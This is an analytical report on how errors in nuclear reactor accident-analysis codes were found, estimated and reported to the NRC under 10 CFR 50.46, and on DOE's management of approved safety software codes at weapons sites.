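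This is a reasonable way to avoid doing the same work twice, but the wait was longer than 16 months for some of the errors. Westinghouse had told the NRC in August 1999 about the zirconium reaction error, which by itself had an effect of more than 50 °F. By June 2002, the plant would have been running for almost three years on an estimate of that effect.

Beaver Valley had also been close to the limit before. In Beaver Valley Power Station's 1992 report, under the same title, Unit 2's large-break temperature was 2,191 °F, which left a margin of 9 °F. In its 1995 report the temperature was 2,174 °F, a margin of 26 °F. The margin was 53 °F in August 2000 and 47 °F in February 2001. These figures may rest on different base analyses, so the changes cannot be attributed to the discovery of errors alone. Even so, for much of a decade the reactor operated with a calculated margin smaller than some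 of the individual corrections in its reports. In November 2004 Pearce (2004), by then the site's vice president, sent the NRC another 30-day notice, about Unit 1's large-break model.

### How vendors sorted their errors

The company that supplied the evaluation model, rather than the plant's owner, usually finds these errors. It sends the NRC a yearly letter about the model in general, and the owner reports how each error changes the results for a particular reactor.

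Westinghouse's *10 CFR 50.46 Annual Notification and Reporting for 2000* (2001) came out three weeks after Myers's second report and describes the same LOCBART errors. It has 31 entries in three groups:

| Group | Entries | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Non-discretionary changes that affect peak temperature | 6 | Cladding emissivity |
| Non-discretionary changes that do not | 20 | A containment program released nitrogen into the wrong compartment |
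| Enhancements and other discretionary changes | 5 | Better diagnostics and general code maintenance |

"Non-discretionary" changes are mostly corrections that Westinghouse had to make after finding an error. Discretionary changes are improvements it chose to make, and it usually applied them only to future analyses. The division helps a reader tell bug fixes from new features and so judge how often the programs were wrong.

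Errors and modelling choices are sometimes hard to tell apart. When NOTRUMP tracked the water level from one section of the reactor to the next, the level could stick at the boundary and upset the calculation of mass and energy. Westinghouse called these errors but added that several aspects came from modelling choices it had documented when it first licensed the code. It classed the correction as partly discretionary and partly not. A maker could use this kind of argument to move an embarrassing entry into a more flattering group, but Westinghouse still put this one among the changes that affect temperature and assigned it a penalty of 13 °F.

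Most of the 20 errors in the second group either affected options that nobody used or had effects too small to matter. Westinghouse corrected many of them anyway but left others in place. For example, LOCBART contained two wrong numbers from a published model of how cladding swells and bursts, 13.6% instead of 13.8% and 1,675 °F instead of 1,652 °F. Westinghouse judged that fixing them would either change nothing or slightly lower the peak temperature, so it put off the correction to a future release and recorded the effect as 0 °F.

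Westinghouse had a better reason to leave a known defect in WCOBRA/TRAC, a newer program for realistic large-break analysis. In its report for 1997, Westinghouse (1998) described a wrong friction factor, but the multipliers it had derived to represent the uncertainty in heat transfer already allowed for the error. Correcting the friction factor would have meant working out the multipliers again, so Westinghouse decided to wait for a major revision that required new ones anyway. This argument is sound as long as everyone who uses the program also uses the multipliers, and nobody later fixes the friction factor without knowing why it was wrong.

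The letters also show gaps in vendors' reporting. In 1998 Westinghouse listed every reportable change since the 1988 amendment and noted that it had never sent the NRC its own annual letters for 1991, 1992 and 1996. The NRC had received that information only from the plants. A clerical error also left one page out of the 1993 report. The page described a revised limit on how far cladding can swell. The Beaver Valley reports list that change as having little or no effect on temperature.

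### Plants that left reporting to the vendor

The opposite happened at plants using models from General Electric (GE), where the vendor wrote to the NRC but the plants did not. GE ended its letters of 1991, 1992, 1993 and 1995 by saying it believed the letters satisfied the rule without further reports from individual utilities, because none of the changes required a new analysis or a change in any plant's operating limits.

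The rule gives little support for this. It requires the licence holder to state the effect on that reactor's limiting case. GE's letters covered all the plants using a model and expressly excluded differences caused by a plant's own systems or fuel.

In April 1997 the NRC issued Information Notice 97-15, *Reporting of errors and changes in large-break loss-of-coolant accident evaluation models*, which concerned fuel vendors' models and compliance with §50.46(a)(3). Two years later a supplement, *Reporting of Errors & Changes in Large-Break/Small-Break Loss-Of-Coolant Evaluation Models*, also covered small breaks.

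The notice led River Bend, a GE-designed reactor in Louisiana, to file its own report. Until then, GE had reported the changes and errors affecting the plant, according to King (1997) in *10 CFR 50.46 (a)(3)(i) Report*. King listed four items going back to 1991. In one, GE's analysis had left out a drain line at the bottom of the reactor vessel, through which extra water would escape. In another, the analysis had used the wrong density for the fuel pellets, and correcting it lowered the calculated temperature by 27 °F. The peak temperature was at most 2,189 °F, which left a margin of only 11 °F, a detail that a general letter about a family of models would not have included.

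Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, had a much larger margin. PECO Energy's *10 CFR 50.46 Reporting Requirements* (1998) gave peak temperatures of 1,795 °F and 1,755 °F for its two reactors, more than 400 °F below the limit. PECO still filed a 30-day report because its reporting total had passed 50 °F. Most of that total was a single entry of 50 °F for the way GE's program responded to small changes in its input. PECO said it had not previously been told of this entry.

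GE had described the sensitivity to the NRC in June 1993, in the same letter that reported a sign error which kept part of the core dry for too long in the calculation. PECO counted the sign error in a January 1997 report but not the sensitivity. The letter helps to explain the omission, because in it GE assured users that existing predictions were valid and that no plant needed to change its evaluation. PECO included the figure only after GE sent it a new summary in October 1998. The delay did no harm because PECO had 400 °F of margin, but at River Bend an uncounted 50 °F would have exceeded the whole margin.

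Vendors later took more care to say who must report errors. Salas (2011) told the NRC on behalf of the fuel supplier AREVA that licensees are obliged to report, and that AREVA was sending its own annual list for information only. But uncertainty about the rule persisted. In 2015 the agency asked for comments on draft guidance, NRC's *Clarification of Reporting Requirements* (2015). It issued the final version in April 2016, when the 50 °F test was more than 27 years old. The title listed in NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2016) also refers to "recent issues" with related guidance that the agency had not approved for use.

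### Whether the estimates can be added

Adding up the separate estimates for Beaver Valley assumes that the corrections do not interact. This assumption may fail near 2,200 °F, because cladding reacts with steam faster as it gets hotter. A correction that adds heat will therefore tend to matter more if another correction has already raised the temperature. Two non-conservative errors together may raise the temperature by more than the sum of their separate effects. Myers acknowledges the problem for small breaks. One penalty there accounts for the heat released when a rod splits and steam reaches the inside of the cladding. This penalty grows exponentially with temperature, so Westinghouse calculated it after including all the other changes. It was 37 °F at Unit 1 and 87 °F at Unit 2, where the small-break temperature was higher.

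Interaction or bad estimation could have used up the margin. At Unit 1, the entries that raise the large-break temperature add up to 234 °F. If they were all 14% too low and the entries that lower it were exactly right, the 33 °F margin would be gone. At Unit 2, the corresponding figure is about 22%. Errors of this size would not be extreme for estimates of this kind.

Many of the estimates were not calculated for the specific reactor they applied to. For several LOCBART errors, Westinghouse ran calculations for a few representative plants, divided all plants into two classes according to when the peak temperature occurs, and assigned each class a bounding value. In another case, it found the same wrong input in the analyses of two plants, calculated a 52 °F penalty for one and applied it to the other. GE did not calculate the missing drain line's effect on temperature, but estimated it at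 less than 10 °F from engineering judgement and earlier analyses.

The programs' results could also shift for numerical reasons. GE found that moving part of one model to a new computer system changed the peak temperature by between −25 and +10 °F. In another model, small changes to the input produced a range of 102 °F in one case. In Westinghouse's NOTRUMP, changes in plant conditions moved the temperature further than the company's engineers expected, and sometimes in the wrong direction, because the program's time steps were too long. It is therefore hard to attach much meaning to an entry of 1 °F, since runs with and without an error may differ partly by numerical accident.

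One weakness of the reporting total is that it depends on how the vendor groups errors. Westinghouse often combined "closely related" errors and gave them one estimate. For example, the Beaver Valley reports list seven minor programming errors in Westinghouse's small-break fuel rod program as a single entry of zero. Two errors of +20 and −20 °F add 40 °F to the reporting total if they are listed separately, but nothing if they are combined. Grouping can make an estimate more accurate because one run captures how the errors interact, but it also lets errors cancel in a total that was supposed to prevent this.

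Vendors had answers to some of these criticisms. A bounding value should be the least favourable result in its class, so most plants would do better than their entry suggests, provided the representative plants do cover the others. Westinghouse also sometimes tested for interactions. When it revised its fuel rod models and fixed an equation that the program was solving twice per step, it ran the large-break case with all the changes and again with only that fix, and concluded that no error was masking another. For the problem with NOTRUMP's time steps, it argued that existing results remained valid because a more accurate solution would probably give lower temperatures. GE said its estimate for the drain line was well within the margins of the safety analysis, which was easier to accept at Peach Bottom than at River Bend.

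The best defence of the method is that the rule treats the sum as temporary. The owner has to tell the regulator what the errors are, how large each one is and when a proper calculation will replace the estimates. Without estimates, owners would have had to rerun the whole chain of programs for every reactor whenever someone found an error that changed the result by a few degrees. Vendors found several such errors a year, so owners would often have had to start again before they finished. For a plant with a margin of 400 °F, adding estimates is clearly good enough.

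However, that plant and one with 33 °F to spare must both report within 30 days and propose a schedule, and a smaller margin does not automatically bring the reanalysis forward. NRC staff can consider the margin when they set the date, but §50.46 does not specify how. At Beaver Valley's Unit 1, one more non-conservative error of 34 °F, less than half the size of the zirconium reaction error, would have taken the total over 2,200 °F. The owner would then have had to propose immediate steps to show that the reactor complied or to change its design or operation, rather than wait for June 2002.

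## 1997 to 2020: errors large enough to change how plants run

When a correction raises the calculated peak temperature above 2,200 °F, the quickest way to lower it is usually to limit the heat that the hottest part of the core may produce.

Engineers measure this heat in kilowatts per foot of fuel rod (kW/ft). The accident calculation assumes the hottest stretch of rod is running at the permitted limit when the pipe breaks. With a lower limit, the rod starts the accident with less stored heat, so the calculated peak falls. The reactor may still be able to run at full power if no part of the core exceeds the new limit.

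Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, used this method in January 1995. B&W Nuclear Technologies' *Part 21 Report* (1995) describes two faults in the accident analyses for Babcock and Wilcox reactors. One program passed the heat content of the cooling water to another only every half second. The value swung rapidly between samples, and the samples taken made the cooling look better than it was. The company had also assumed the wrong worst case for the amount of water in the emergency tanks. With both faults corrected, the calculated temperature two feet up the core exceeded 2,200 °F. The company estimated that the heat limit at that height had to come down by 0.3 to 1.3 kW/ft, depending on the plant and fuel. Davis-Besse added a penalty of 1.5 kW/ft to the software that compares measured power with the limits.

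Under §50.46(a)(2), the NRC's director of reactor regulation can also impose a restriction if a cooling evaluation does not meet the rule, without showing that the fuel would overheat. But the power is discretionary, and vendors often act first. In both 1997 and 2014, the vendor recommended tighter limits weeks before it reported the defect to the NRC.

### A calculation from 1975

Some of the energy produced in a fuel rod ends up in the rods around it. ABB Combustion Engineering, a reactor and fuel vendor, used a factor to represent how much stayed in the hottest rod. The original value, 0.94, came partly from calculations the company sent to the regulator in 1971. Newer fuel designs spread power more evenly, so the hottest rod lost less of its energy to the rods around it. In 1975 the company therefore calculated new factors with a different program, MORSE.

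To check MORSE, the company ran a case from the 1971 work and got essentially the same answer. However, both the test case and the new calculations assumed that liquid water surrounded the rods. In a loss-of-coolant accident, much of that water turns to steam, an effect called voiding, which changes how the energy spreads. Because the test case also left out voiding, it could not have revealed the omission in the new calculations.

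According to ABB Combustion Engineering's *Part 21 Report* (1997), the company learned of the problem on 9 July 1997, 22 years after the calculation. Its staff expected the old factors to remain valid, because the 1971 results had shown only a small effect from steam and the 1975 work contained some pessimistic assumptions. But a newer program showed that the hottest rod absorbed 0.5 to 1.5% more energy than the company had calculated, which raised the peak temperature in a large break by about 20 to 60 °F.

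The error affected ten reactors at six sites. ABB Combustion Engineering told their owners on 11 July and sent the NRC its written report on 14 August. It advised each owner either to confirm that the plant had enough margin to absorb the error or to cut the heat limit by 0.2 kW/ft. ABB warned that corrected temperatures for some reactors could exceed 2,200 °F, depending on their original results and any other conservatism in their analyses, but its report gave no corrected temperature for any of the ten.

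### Fuel that conducts less heat as it ages

The thermal conductivity case involved far more plants and took much longer to resolve. Heat flows from the centre of a fuel pellet to its edge, then through the cladding into the water. *Nuclear Safety Temperature Calculations* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, gives typical temperatures of 1,652 °F at the pellet's centre and 758 °F at its edge for a boiling-water reactor at full power.

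As fuel ages, radiation damage, cracking and the build-up of fission products make the pellet conduct heat less well. The centre must then be hotter to transfer the same amount of heat outward, so the pellet holds more heat when an accident begins. Once the water has escaped, this heat spreads into the cladding. A model that gives old fuel the conductivity of new fuel starts the simulated accident with a pellet that is too cool and is likely to underestimate the peak temperature.

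The NRC had approved several such models. Staff told the agency's safety advisers that the test data had been inconclusive at the time, according to the meeting transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013). The best evidence came from Halden, a Norwegian research reactor where instruments recorded temperatures at the centre of fuel rods during operation, but it had no such measurements from heavily used fuel before 1990. When the NRC approved General Electric's older fuel model, there was very little temperature data of any kind to test it against.

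The models had still matched other measurements. Fuel releases gas as it is used up, and engineers can measure the amount by puncturing a rod. Hotter fuel releases more gas, so a model that made the pellets too cool should have predicted too little gas. But nobody could easily measure how fast gas moves through the fuel, so the models' makers could raise that rate until the predicted total matched the measured one.

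One adviser, Sam Armijo, suggested that the loss of conductivity was therefore already "in there somewhere". Paul Clifford of the NRC staff replied that this tuning could correct the gas release but would leave the fuel temperature artificially low, which would affect other calculations. This matters for accident analysis because the heat stored in a pellet depends on its temperature. Vendors found that some of their results were still conservative, while others needed correction factors.

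The NRC had heard about the effect of reduced pellet conductivity long before it acted. In August 1998 it sent plants an information notice about Westinghouse's fuel program, PAD, which underestimated cladding corrosion in heavily used fuel (NRC 1998). Westinghouse had also concluded that if a gap reopened between pellet and cladding, the pellet's reduced conductivity would raise the fuel temperature further. This was a secondary point in the notice, and Westinghouse's planned correction concerned the corrosion data.

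The NRC issued Information Notice 2009-23 on the subject in October 2009. According to *Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, a later NRC review of a reactor design, the notice's main finding was that fuel programs the agency approved before 1999 did not model the drop in the fuel's thermal conductivity with irradiation. The NRC warned in the notice that peak cladding temperatures might be higher than previously understood.

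In December 2011 Westinghouse told the NRC that, in an analysis for one plant, the effect could raise the peak temperature by more than 100 °F. The agency then issued a second notice, listed in NRC's *Information Notices* as number 2011-21 and dated 13 December. In it, the agency warned that the error could push the results for a number of plants over 2,200 °F.

Two months later, on 17 February 2012, the NRC announced letters to the owners of 11 reactors that used Westinghouse's realistic accident models and had reported peak temperatures above 2,000 °F. Both Beaver Valley reactors were among them. The agency wrote under §50.54(f), which lets it demand information to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Owners had until 19 March to reply. If they could not show that their plants met the rules, NRC staff would recommend restricting operation until the owners took acceptable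 action.

Another 23 plants that used the Westinghouse models received copies to remind them that they also had to deal with the error. Watts Bar Unit 1, a reactor with a lower reported temperature, received NRC's message for awareness only. A cut-off of 2,000 °F made sense for an effect of just over 100 °F, but it would miss some plants if the effect were much larger. A year later, NRC staff told the advisers that estimates ranged from no effect to 200 or 300 °F. Those estimates covered several vendors' models, so they don't show that the agency missed a Westinghouse plant.

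Westinghouse reviewed its engineering data and concluded that there was reasonable assurance of safe operation, according to an NRC inspection report. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear was much more pessimistic in *Nuclear fuel at 11 Westinghouse PWRs at risk of dangerously overheating*. That headline went further than the evidence, since the NRC had found that the calculations might be wrong and was asking for the correct temperatures. But until the owners replied, the agency could not rule out that some plants exceeded the limit.

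By February 2013 the NRC had received 50 to 60 reports on the effect. Chris Jackson of the NRC staff told the advisers that all vendors had taken some action, but that the agency had not yet reached a conclusion.

### Six Babcock and Wilcox reactors in 2014

Twenty months after that meeting, the fuel supplier AREVA found that the same effect could take six more reactors over the limit. The error was in two of its fuel programs, TACO3 and GDTACO, which supplied accident analyses for Babcock and Wilcox reactors. AREVA's *10 CFR Part 21 Notification for a Defect in LOCA Analyses* (2014) lists the three Oconee reactors in South Carolina, Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1, Three Mile Island Unit 1 and Davis-Besse. The notification does not give the date the flawed model entered use.

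FirstEnergy's *Deficiency in Loss of Coolant Accident Analysis* (2015), the event report from Davis-Besse's owner, says AREVA found the problem while developing new programs with more recent data. The table combines dates from that report, AREVA's report and the regulator's page for event 50636, NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 26, 2014* (2014).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 October 2014 | AREVA has information about the defect |
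| 20 October | AREVA warns owners; Arkansas Nuclear One adopts tighter limits |
| 23 October | Davis-Besse adopts tighter limits |
| 25 November | AREVA completes its evaluation and notifies the NRC; the owners of five of the six reactors report the same day |
| 16 December | AREVA sends its written Part 21 report |
| 19 December | FirstEnergy sends its 30-day report, with a schedule for a new analysis |
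| 23 January 2015 | FirstEnergy sends its written event report |

AREVA recommended cutting the heat limit by 2 kW/ft for fuel in the middle of its life, ten times the reduction that ABB Combustion Engineering had suggested in 1997. The owner of Davis-Besse lowered the permitted power peaks in older fuel. For operation below 92% power, it also tightened the limits on the difference in power between the top and bottom of the core, as measured by detectors outside the core. Duke Energy found that its existing limits at Oconee were strict enough.

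For Davis-Besse, the corrected peak temperature was 2,513 °F. FirstEnergy did not give the original figure, but it can't have been above 2,200 °F if the plant complied with the rule, so Lochbaum puts the error at 313 °F or more in the unsafe direction. The corrected figure was for a core running at the old heat limits. AREVA calculated that its lower limits would bring the peak back within 2,200 °F, and Davis-Besse had been using them for a month when the corrected figure arrived.

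To check operation before October 2014, FirstEnergy developed a method with AREVA and found no power peak in the previous three years that would have raised the temperature above the original calculated value. It concluded that the error had very low safety significance. The result is good evidence that the core had been running well inside its permitted limits, but the owner and the vendor devised the check themselves, and it does not cover any earlier years in which the faulty model was in use. The old limits would also have allowed FirstEnergy to run the core with higher peaks.

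FirstEnergy believed the fuel had never been in danger, but it still had to file the event under a legal category for conditions that "significantly degraded plant safety". The category applied because the analysis no longer supported the limits the plant had been using.

The delay is harder to defend, because the NRC had warned the whole industry about this effect in 2009, five years before AREVA discovered that the correction would take these reactors over the limit. Once its new programs exposed the problem, AREVA warned owners within a day. But the NRC's general notice had not been enough to make every vendor promptly measure the missing effect in every model still in use.

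### Putting reported errors into the design documents

An owner or vendor may report every error on time and still leave the wrong numbers in the documents that engineers use. This happened with GE Hitachi's Advanced Boiling-Water Reactor (ABWR). The NRC certified the design in 1997, so a utility could use it in a licence application without the agency reviewing it all again.

The certified accident analysis used General Electric programs that the NRC had approved in 1984. GE Hitachi applied to renew the certification in December 2010, and from 2012 to 2015 it sent the NRC yearly reports of errors and changes that affected the ABWR's accident model. But its revised design document of February 2016 still had the old temperatures. In July 2016 NRC staff told the company that the document did not meet the renewal rule, which requires an applicant to update all the earlier information.

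GE Hitachi's first full list of errors and changes added up to 220 °F. Engineers had found the errors while analysing other boiling-water reactors and had chosen cautious estimates for the ABWR. After NRC staff began an audit in August 2018, the company checked more closely whether each entry applied, and by January 2019 it had reduced the total to 75 °F.

GE Hitachi removed some entries for straightforward reasons. Two concerned input errors in other analyses that were not in the ABWR's input, and two concerned moves to new computer systems on which nobody had run the ABWR analysis. GE Hitachi also removed an entry of about 50 °F for the distribution of power along the fuel, because water would keep the core covered throughout the accident.

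The 45 °F conductivity entry was more contentious. GE Hitachi argued that it did not matter because new fuel, which has not yet lost conductivity, gives the highest accident temperature. NRC staff disagreed in part, because experience at other plants had shown that fuel in its second period of use could get hotter. They accepted the removal because the core would still be under water and extra boiling would carry away the additional heat. The staff also rejected the company's claim that none of the errors could affect the analysis of radioactive releases. They found four that might, but judged that the total release would hardly change.

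GE Hitachi then proposed adding a column to the design document with every peak temperature raised by 75 °F, which brought the highest to 1,225 °F. The company made the same correction in the plant's risk assessment, which had used the same accident programs. NRC staff accepted the added estimate without requiring a new run. Although 75 °F was above the 50 °F threshold for a significant change, the staff considered the errors relatively minor because the highest temperature was still 975 °F below the limit.

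The reduction from 220 to 75 °F shows how much a generic estimate can overstate an error for a particular design. The review took more than eight years from the renewal application to the proposed new column, which was tolerable with this much margin. A utility relying on the earlier document would have had to find the error reports separately to learn that its temperatures were out of date.

### Too many errors, or enough margin?

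Lochbaum argues that errors that understate fuel temperature are "not uncommon" and that the NRC treats them too lightly. Besides Davis-Besse, he cites a 109 °F underestimate at Salem in New Jersey, reported in 1994, and a 225 °F underestimate at Oconee in 2012. He objects that the NRC took no action against Davis-Besse's owner for exceeding the limit by more than 300 °F.

The record supports his claim about frequency. In 2001 Framatome reported that a program it had supplied to four licensees used the wrong reference temperature and so overestimated how well fuel conducts heat, according to NRC's *Part 21 Report* (2001). Four years later, Framatome ANP's *10 CFR Part 21 Notification of an Error in BWR Operating Limits* (2005) disclosed another error, this one in the operating limits for boiling-water reactors, including the heat limit. Vendors did not find every problem themselves. Siemens'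 *Part 21 Report* (1997) followed an inspection in which the NRC found that the company had too little test data to estimate the uncertainty in one of its fuel limits. These cases show that such errors recur, but they do not show what share of calculations is wrong.

Lochbaum's examples also show why the NRC considers margin as well as the size of an error. After correction, the calculated temperatures were 1,660 °F at Salem and 1,686 °F at Oconee, both more than 500 °F below the limit. He is mistaken that the rule lets owners keep smaller changes from the NRC, because they must report them every year.

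Fining Davis-Besse's owner would have punished it for a mistake in its supplier's programs, even though the owner had adopted the recommended limits within three days. A fine might also have discouraged companies from looking for errors in old models. Lochbaum's criticism would be stronger if it addressed the five years between the NRC's notice and AREVA's discovery, when a deadline for checking every affected model could have exposed the problem sooner.

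The NRC's case for continued operation rests partly on safety margin that the calculated temperature does not reflect. NRC's *ECCS Performance Safety Assessment and Audit Report*, originally dated September 2011, cites an earlier staff assessment prompted by research on how cladding becomes brittle. The staff had concluded that operating reactors as a group had sufficient margin because of the cladding's measured performance, the power that fuel rods actually produce and the pessimistic assumptions in the analyses. Davis-Besse's three-year check supports the point about actual power. But the staff assessment predates Westinghouse's report of an effect above 100 °F and AREVA's discovery, and assumptions pessimistic enough to offset one error may not offset several. The NRC therefore still needed plant-by-plant answers in 2012.

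## 2002 to 2026: approved lists, error notices and retirement of codes at Department of Energy sites

Contractors at the Department of Energy's (DOE) nuclear weapons sites use analysis codes to decide how much protection a building needs. An analyst imagines an accident, such as a fire in a room where people handle plutonium, runs a program to estimate the radiation dose or chemical exposure nearby, and compares the estimate with a threshold in DOE's standards. If the estimate is high enough, the contractor must consider or install safety controls, which it must design, buy, maintain and inspect more strictly than ordinary equipment. If a non-conservative error keeps the estimate below the threshold, the building may never get those controls.

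### Thirteen years of warnings

By 2002 DOE had known for 13 years that it had too little control over the quality of these programs. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the weapons sites, traced the concern to a bulletin that DOE's safety office issued in December 1989 (*Quality Assurance for Safety-Related Software*, 2002). In 1997 a DOE assessment found that only a small fraction of accident analysis codes met the industry's quality standards.

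In January 2000 the Board asked DOE for a corrective plan within 60 days, but DOE took more than eight months to deliver one. The Board found the plan inadequate and asked for another, which DOE never delivered. A later attempt stalled because of disagreements within DOE about objectives and funding. On 23 September 2002 the Board unanimously approved Recommendation 2002-1.

The Board wanted DOE to decide who was responsible for safety software, give the work to people with the right expertise, write quality requirements into its directives and identify where more research was needed. It also asked DOE to name recommended programs for design and accident analysis, and to put an organisation in charge of each one. That organisation would control versions, train and support users, and tell them about "problems and fixes".

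Under Part 21, a nuclear supplier that can't evaluate a deviation must inform its customers. But many of the programs used at DOE sites came from other federal agencies and laboratories. For example, ALOHA, which models chemical releases, belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Unless DOE named an owner for each program, nobody was clearly responsible for warning every site about an error.

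### One approved version of each code

DOE accepted the recommendation in November 2002 and issued its *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2002-1* (2003) the following March. The plan created the Safety Software Central Registry, a short list of widely used "toolbox" codes. The registry's staff would help users and pass on notices of problems, while each code's owner would maintain it. In August 2003 DOE issued a notice that made running the registry an ongoing duty.

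The Department of Energy's *Safety Software Guide for Use with 10 CFR 830 Subpart A* (2005) lists the first six approved codes: ALOHA and EPIcode for chemical releases, GENII and MACCS2 for radioactive releases, CFAST for fires, and MELCOR for the share of released material that leaks out of a building. DOE later added HotSpot, another program for releases, and IMBA, which is used in radiation protection. Each approval covered one specific version of a code, so new versions were not automatically approved.

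Independent reviewers did a "gap analysis" of each of the six codes, comparing the developer's plans, design documents, test reports, error notices and manuals with DOE's quality requirements. They rated each requirement as met, partly met, not met or uncertain. DOE's procedure for later additions allowed a code with unmet requirements onto the list if its sponsor made a compelling technical case and wrote guidance on the code's weaknesses.

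In February 2008 Podonsky (2008), DOE's chief health, safety and security officer, told the Board that the six gap analyses had found no software errors that would have made results non-conservative at defence nuclear facilities. But he said DOE had not finished the follow-up work to close the gaps.

Under the 2003 plan, analysts could treat the codes as a "safe harbor" once DOE had upgraded them. They would then need only to cite the code and version and show that they had used it in the right context with suitable inputs. But the guide already described the six codes as a safe harbor in June 2005, and said that qualified analysts need not defend the programs any further. DOE therefore granted the benefit at least two and a half years before it finished the upgrades that were supposed to justify it.

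The finding of no non-conservative errors also gave limited reassurance, because the reviewers worked largely from documents. In 2009 DOE issued a safety advisory about MACCS2. In certain situations the program gave "erroneous" and "unrealistic" results without stopping or showing a warning, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE's Safety Software Central Registry* (2022). The error affected the program's estimate of how much a plume thins out as it travels. The Board's staff did not state whether the error made doses look too high or too low, so it does not necessarily contradict Podonsky's letter, but it does show that a code could go through the review and still give wrong results without warning.

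The 2003 plan did little to address results that contractors had already produced. DOE would review the programs in current use, but not those that contractors had stopped using. Staff would examine an older program only if someone questioned it. They would then use the "unreviewed safety question" process, if possible once for all the affected facilities, to avoid a lot of repeated work.

### What the quality standard requires

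In 2022, DOE's quality assurance order required contractors to use NQA-1 or an equivalent standard for safety software. NQA-1 is a nuclear quality standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Its Subpart 2.7 covers software, and the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) reproduces the 2008 text in a checklist for auditing suppliers.

Under paragraph 204, as under DOE's guide, an organisation first decides whether a reported problem is really an error, and tells the person who reported it the result. If the problem is an error, the organisation's method must establish, "as appropriate":

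- which parts of the software and its documentation the error involves;
- how it affects past and present use of the program;
- how the correction affects earlier development work;
- how users will learn of the error, its impact and ways to avoid it until the correction arrives.

The last item is the most useful to an analyst in the middle of a calculation, who needs to know which option to avoid. DOE's guide is weaker on this point because it refers only to developing "mitigation strategies", but it goes further than NQA-1 by also covering future work. Unlike the guide, NQA-1 becomes binding when an order or contract requires it.

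Paragraph 204 sets no deadline for warning users. It does not require anyone to rerun old calculations either, although an organisation probably could not determine how an error affected past use without rerunning some of them.

The guide lets organisations handle problems in simple calculation tools, such as spreadsheets, less formally, through office correspondence that describes the fault and the planned correction. This applies even to spreadsheets at the guide's highest risk level, which includes software whose failure could make a safety analysis non-conservative. An email may be enough when only one engineer uses the spreadsheet, but it is a poor record if colleagues have copied the file.

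When an organisation buys software, paragraph 301 requires the purchase documents to state how the supplier will report errors to the customer. Free software usually comes without such documents, so paragraph 302 requires the user's organisation to evaluate the program, as well as each revision from a developer that does not have to follow the standard. A site must therefore evaluate such a revision before installing it, even if it fixes a bug.

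### Errors in programs nobody runs any more

Under paragraph 407, an organisation that retires software ends support for it and must prevent its routine use. A site might do this by removing the program from analysts' computers or blocking access to it. The word "routine" seems to allow an archived copy, which an engineer could run to reproduce an old result.

Someone may well need that copy. Suppose a contractor designs a filter system with version 2 of a program, and the supplier later retires version 2 and replaces it with version 3. Five years later a user finds a wrong formula in version 3, and the supplier sees that the formula came from version 2. Nobody runs version 2 any more, but the filters designed with it are still in the building. If the supplier warns only the users of version 3, the building's owner will not hear about the error.

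Under item 10 of EFCOG's checklist, an auditor checks whether the supplier adequately manages errors, "including impact on past and present use of active and retired software". Paragraph 204 also refers to past use, but an auditor might read that as past use of a program still in service, whereas the checklist explicitly includes retired software. Item 10 also covers how the supplier makes sure that it receives, evaluates and passes on error notices, so an auditor should look for a list of former users as well as current ones.

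EFCOG wrote the checklist because audits of software suppliers had been inconsistent and audit teams had not always included a software specialist. Contractors are meant to adapt it, and a supplier that does not satisfy item 10 breaks a rule only if its contract or quality programme includes the same requirement.

### How the approved versions aged

The registry depended on DOE reviewing new releases about as fast as developers produced them. In 2008 DOE acknowledged that it had not evaluated the newer versions of the codes. In 2018 an assessment commissioned by DOE concluded that the registry did not meet the intent of the 2003 plan, partly for this reason. The reviews it examined had taken from about one and a half to five years.

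Reviews were slow partly because the DOE office in charge had no staff dedicated to evaluating software and relied on people with other jobs. Reviewers also often had to wait for developers to improve their documentation, and DOE usually could not order developers to hurry because it did not fund many of them. In one case, DOE's evaluators helped a developer write the documents that they then evaluated. This may have sped up the review, but it weakened the independence that DOE had promised.

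By August 2022, when the Board sent its review to the Secretary of Energy, the approved version of MACCS2 was 17 years older than the latest release. The approved versions of EPIcode and MELCOR were also still the ones DOE had evaluated when it set up the registry. DOE had replaced the approved versions of ALOHA, CFAST and GENII, but some of the replacements were out of date too.

DOE's 2004 guidance for MACCS2 recommended default values for deposition velocity, the rate at which material settles out of a plume onto the ground. If the value is too high, the program removes too much material from the air and calculates too low a dose further downwind. DOE later found that its defaults might be non-conservative. The Board had asked it in May 2010 for a technically defensible basis for a default in the guidance, as the Department of Energy (2010) acknowledged in its reply that November. DOE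 revised its general guidance in 2011 and 2014, but by 2022 it had not corrected the 2004 guidance. An analyst who followed DOE's recommendations for this approved program could therefore calculate a dose that DOE considered potentially too low.

Error notices did not reliably reach users. The communication forum DOE had set up for users no longer worked. A newer web forum did not necessarily reach everyone who ran the codes, and some developers expected users to check their websites for announcements. In 2011 DOE had circulated warnings about two other programs, Radcalc and SASSI, through its operating experience programme, so it had a way to send out important notices. But it kept no single list of known errors for any code, and the registry's web page did not mention or link to the 2009 advisory on MACCS2.

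The Board's staff knew of no safety calculation that was wrong because of a fault in a registry code, though they had not searched systematically for one. They advised DOE to keep recommending and evaluating codes centrally, but to find a lasting way to do it.

### What contractors were running

DOE then asked 11 contractors at five sites about their use of the codes. Smith, director of DOE's Office of Nuclear Safety, reported the results in *Safety Software Central Registry Path Forward*. Overall, 43% of the answers were that the contractor used the registry version of a code, 17% that it used a newer version, and 40% that it did not use the code. The table lists Smith's figures for each code beside the approved versions.

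| Code | Approved version (year) | Do not use the code | Use approved version | Use newer version |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALOHA | 5.4.4 (2014) | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| CFAST | 7.1.1 (2017) | 45% | 18% | 36% |
| EPIcode | 7.0 (2004) | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| GENII | 2.10.1 (2013) | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| HotSpot | 2.07.01 (2010) | 27% | 64% | 45% |
| IMBA | 4.0.28 (2006) | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| MACCS2 | 1.13.1 (2004) | 18% | 73% | 27% |
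| MELCOR | 1.8.5 (2004) | 73% | 18% | 9% |

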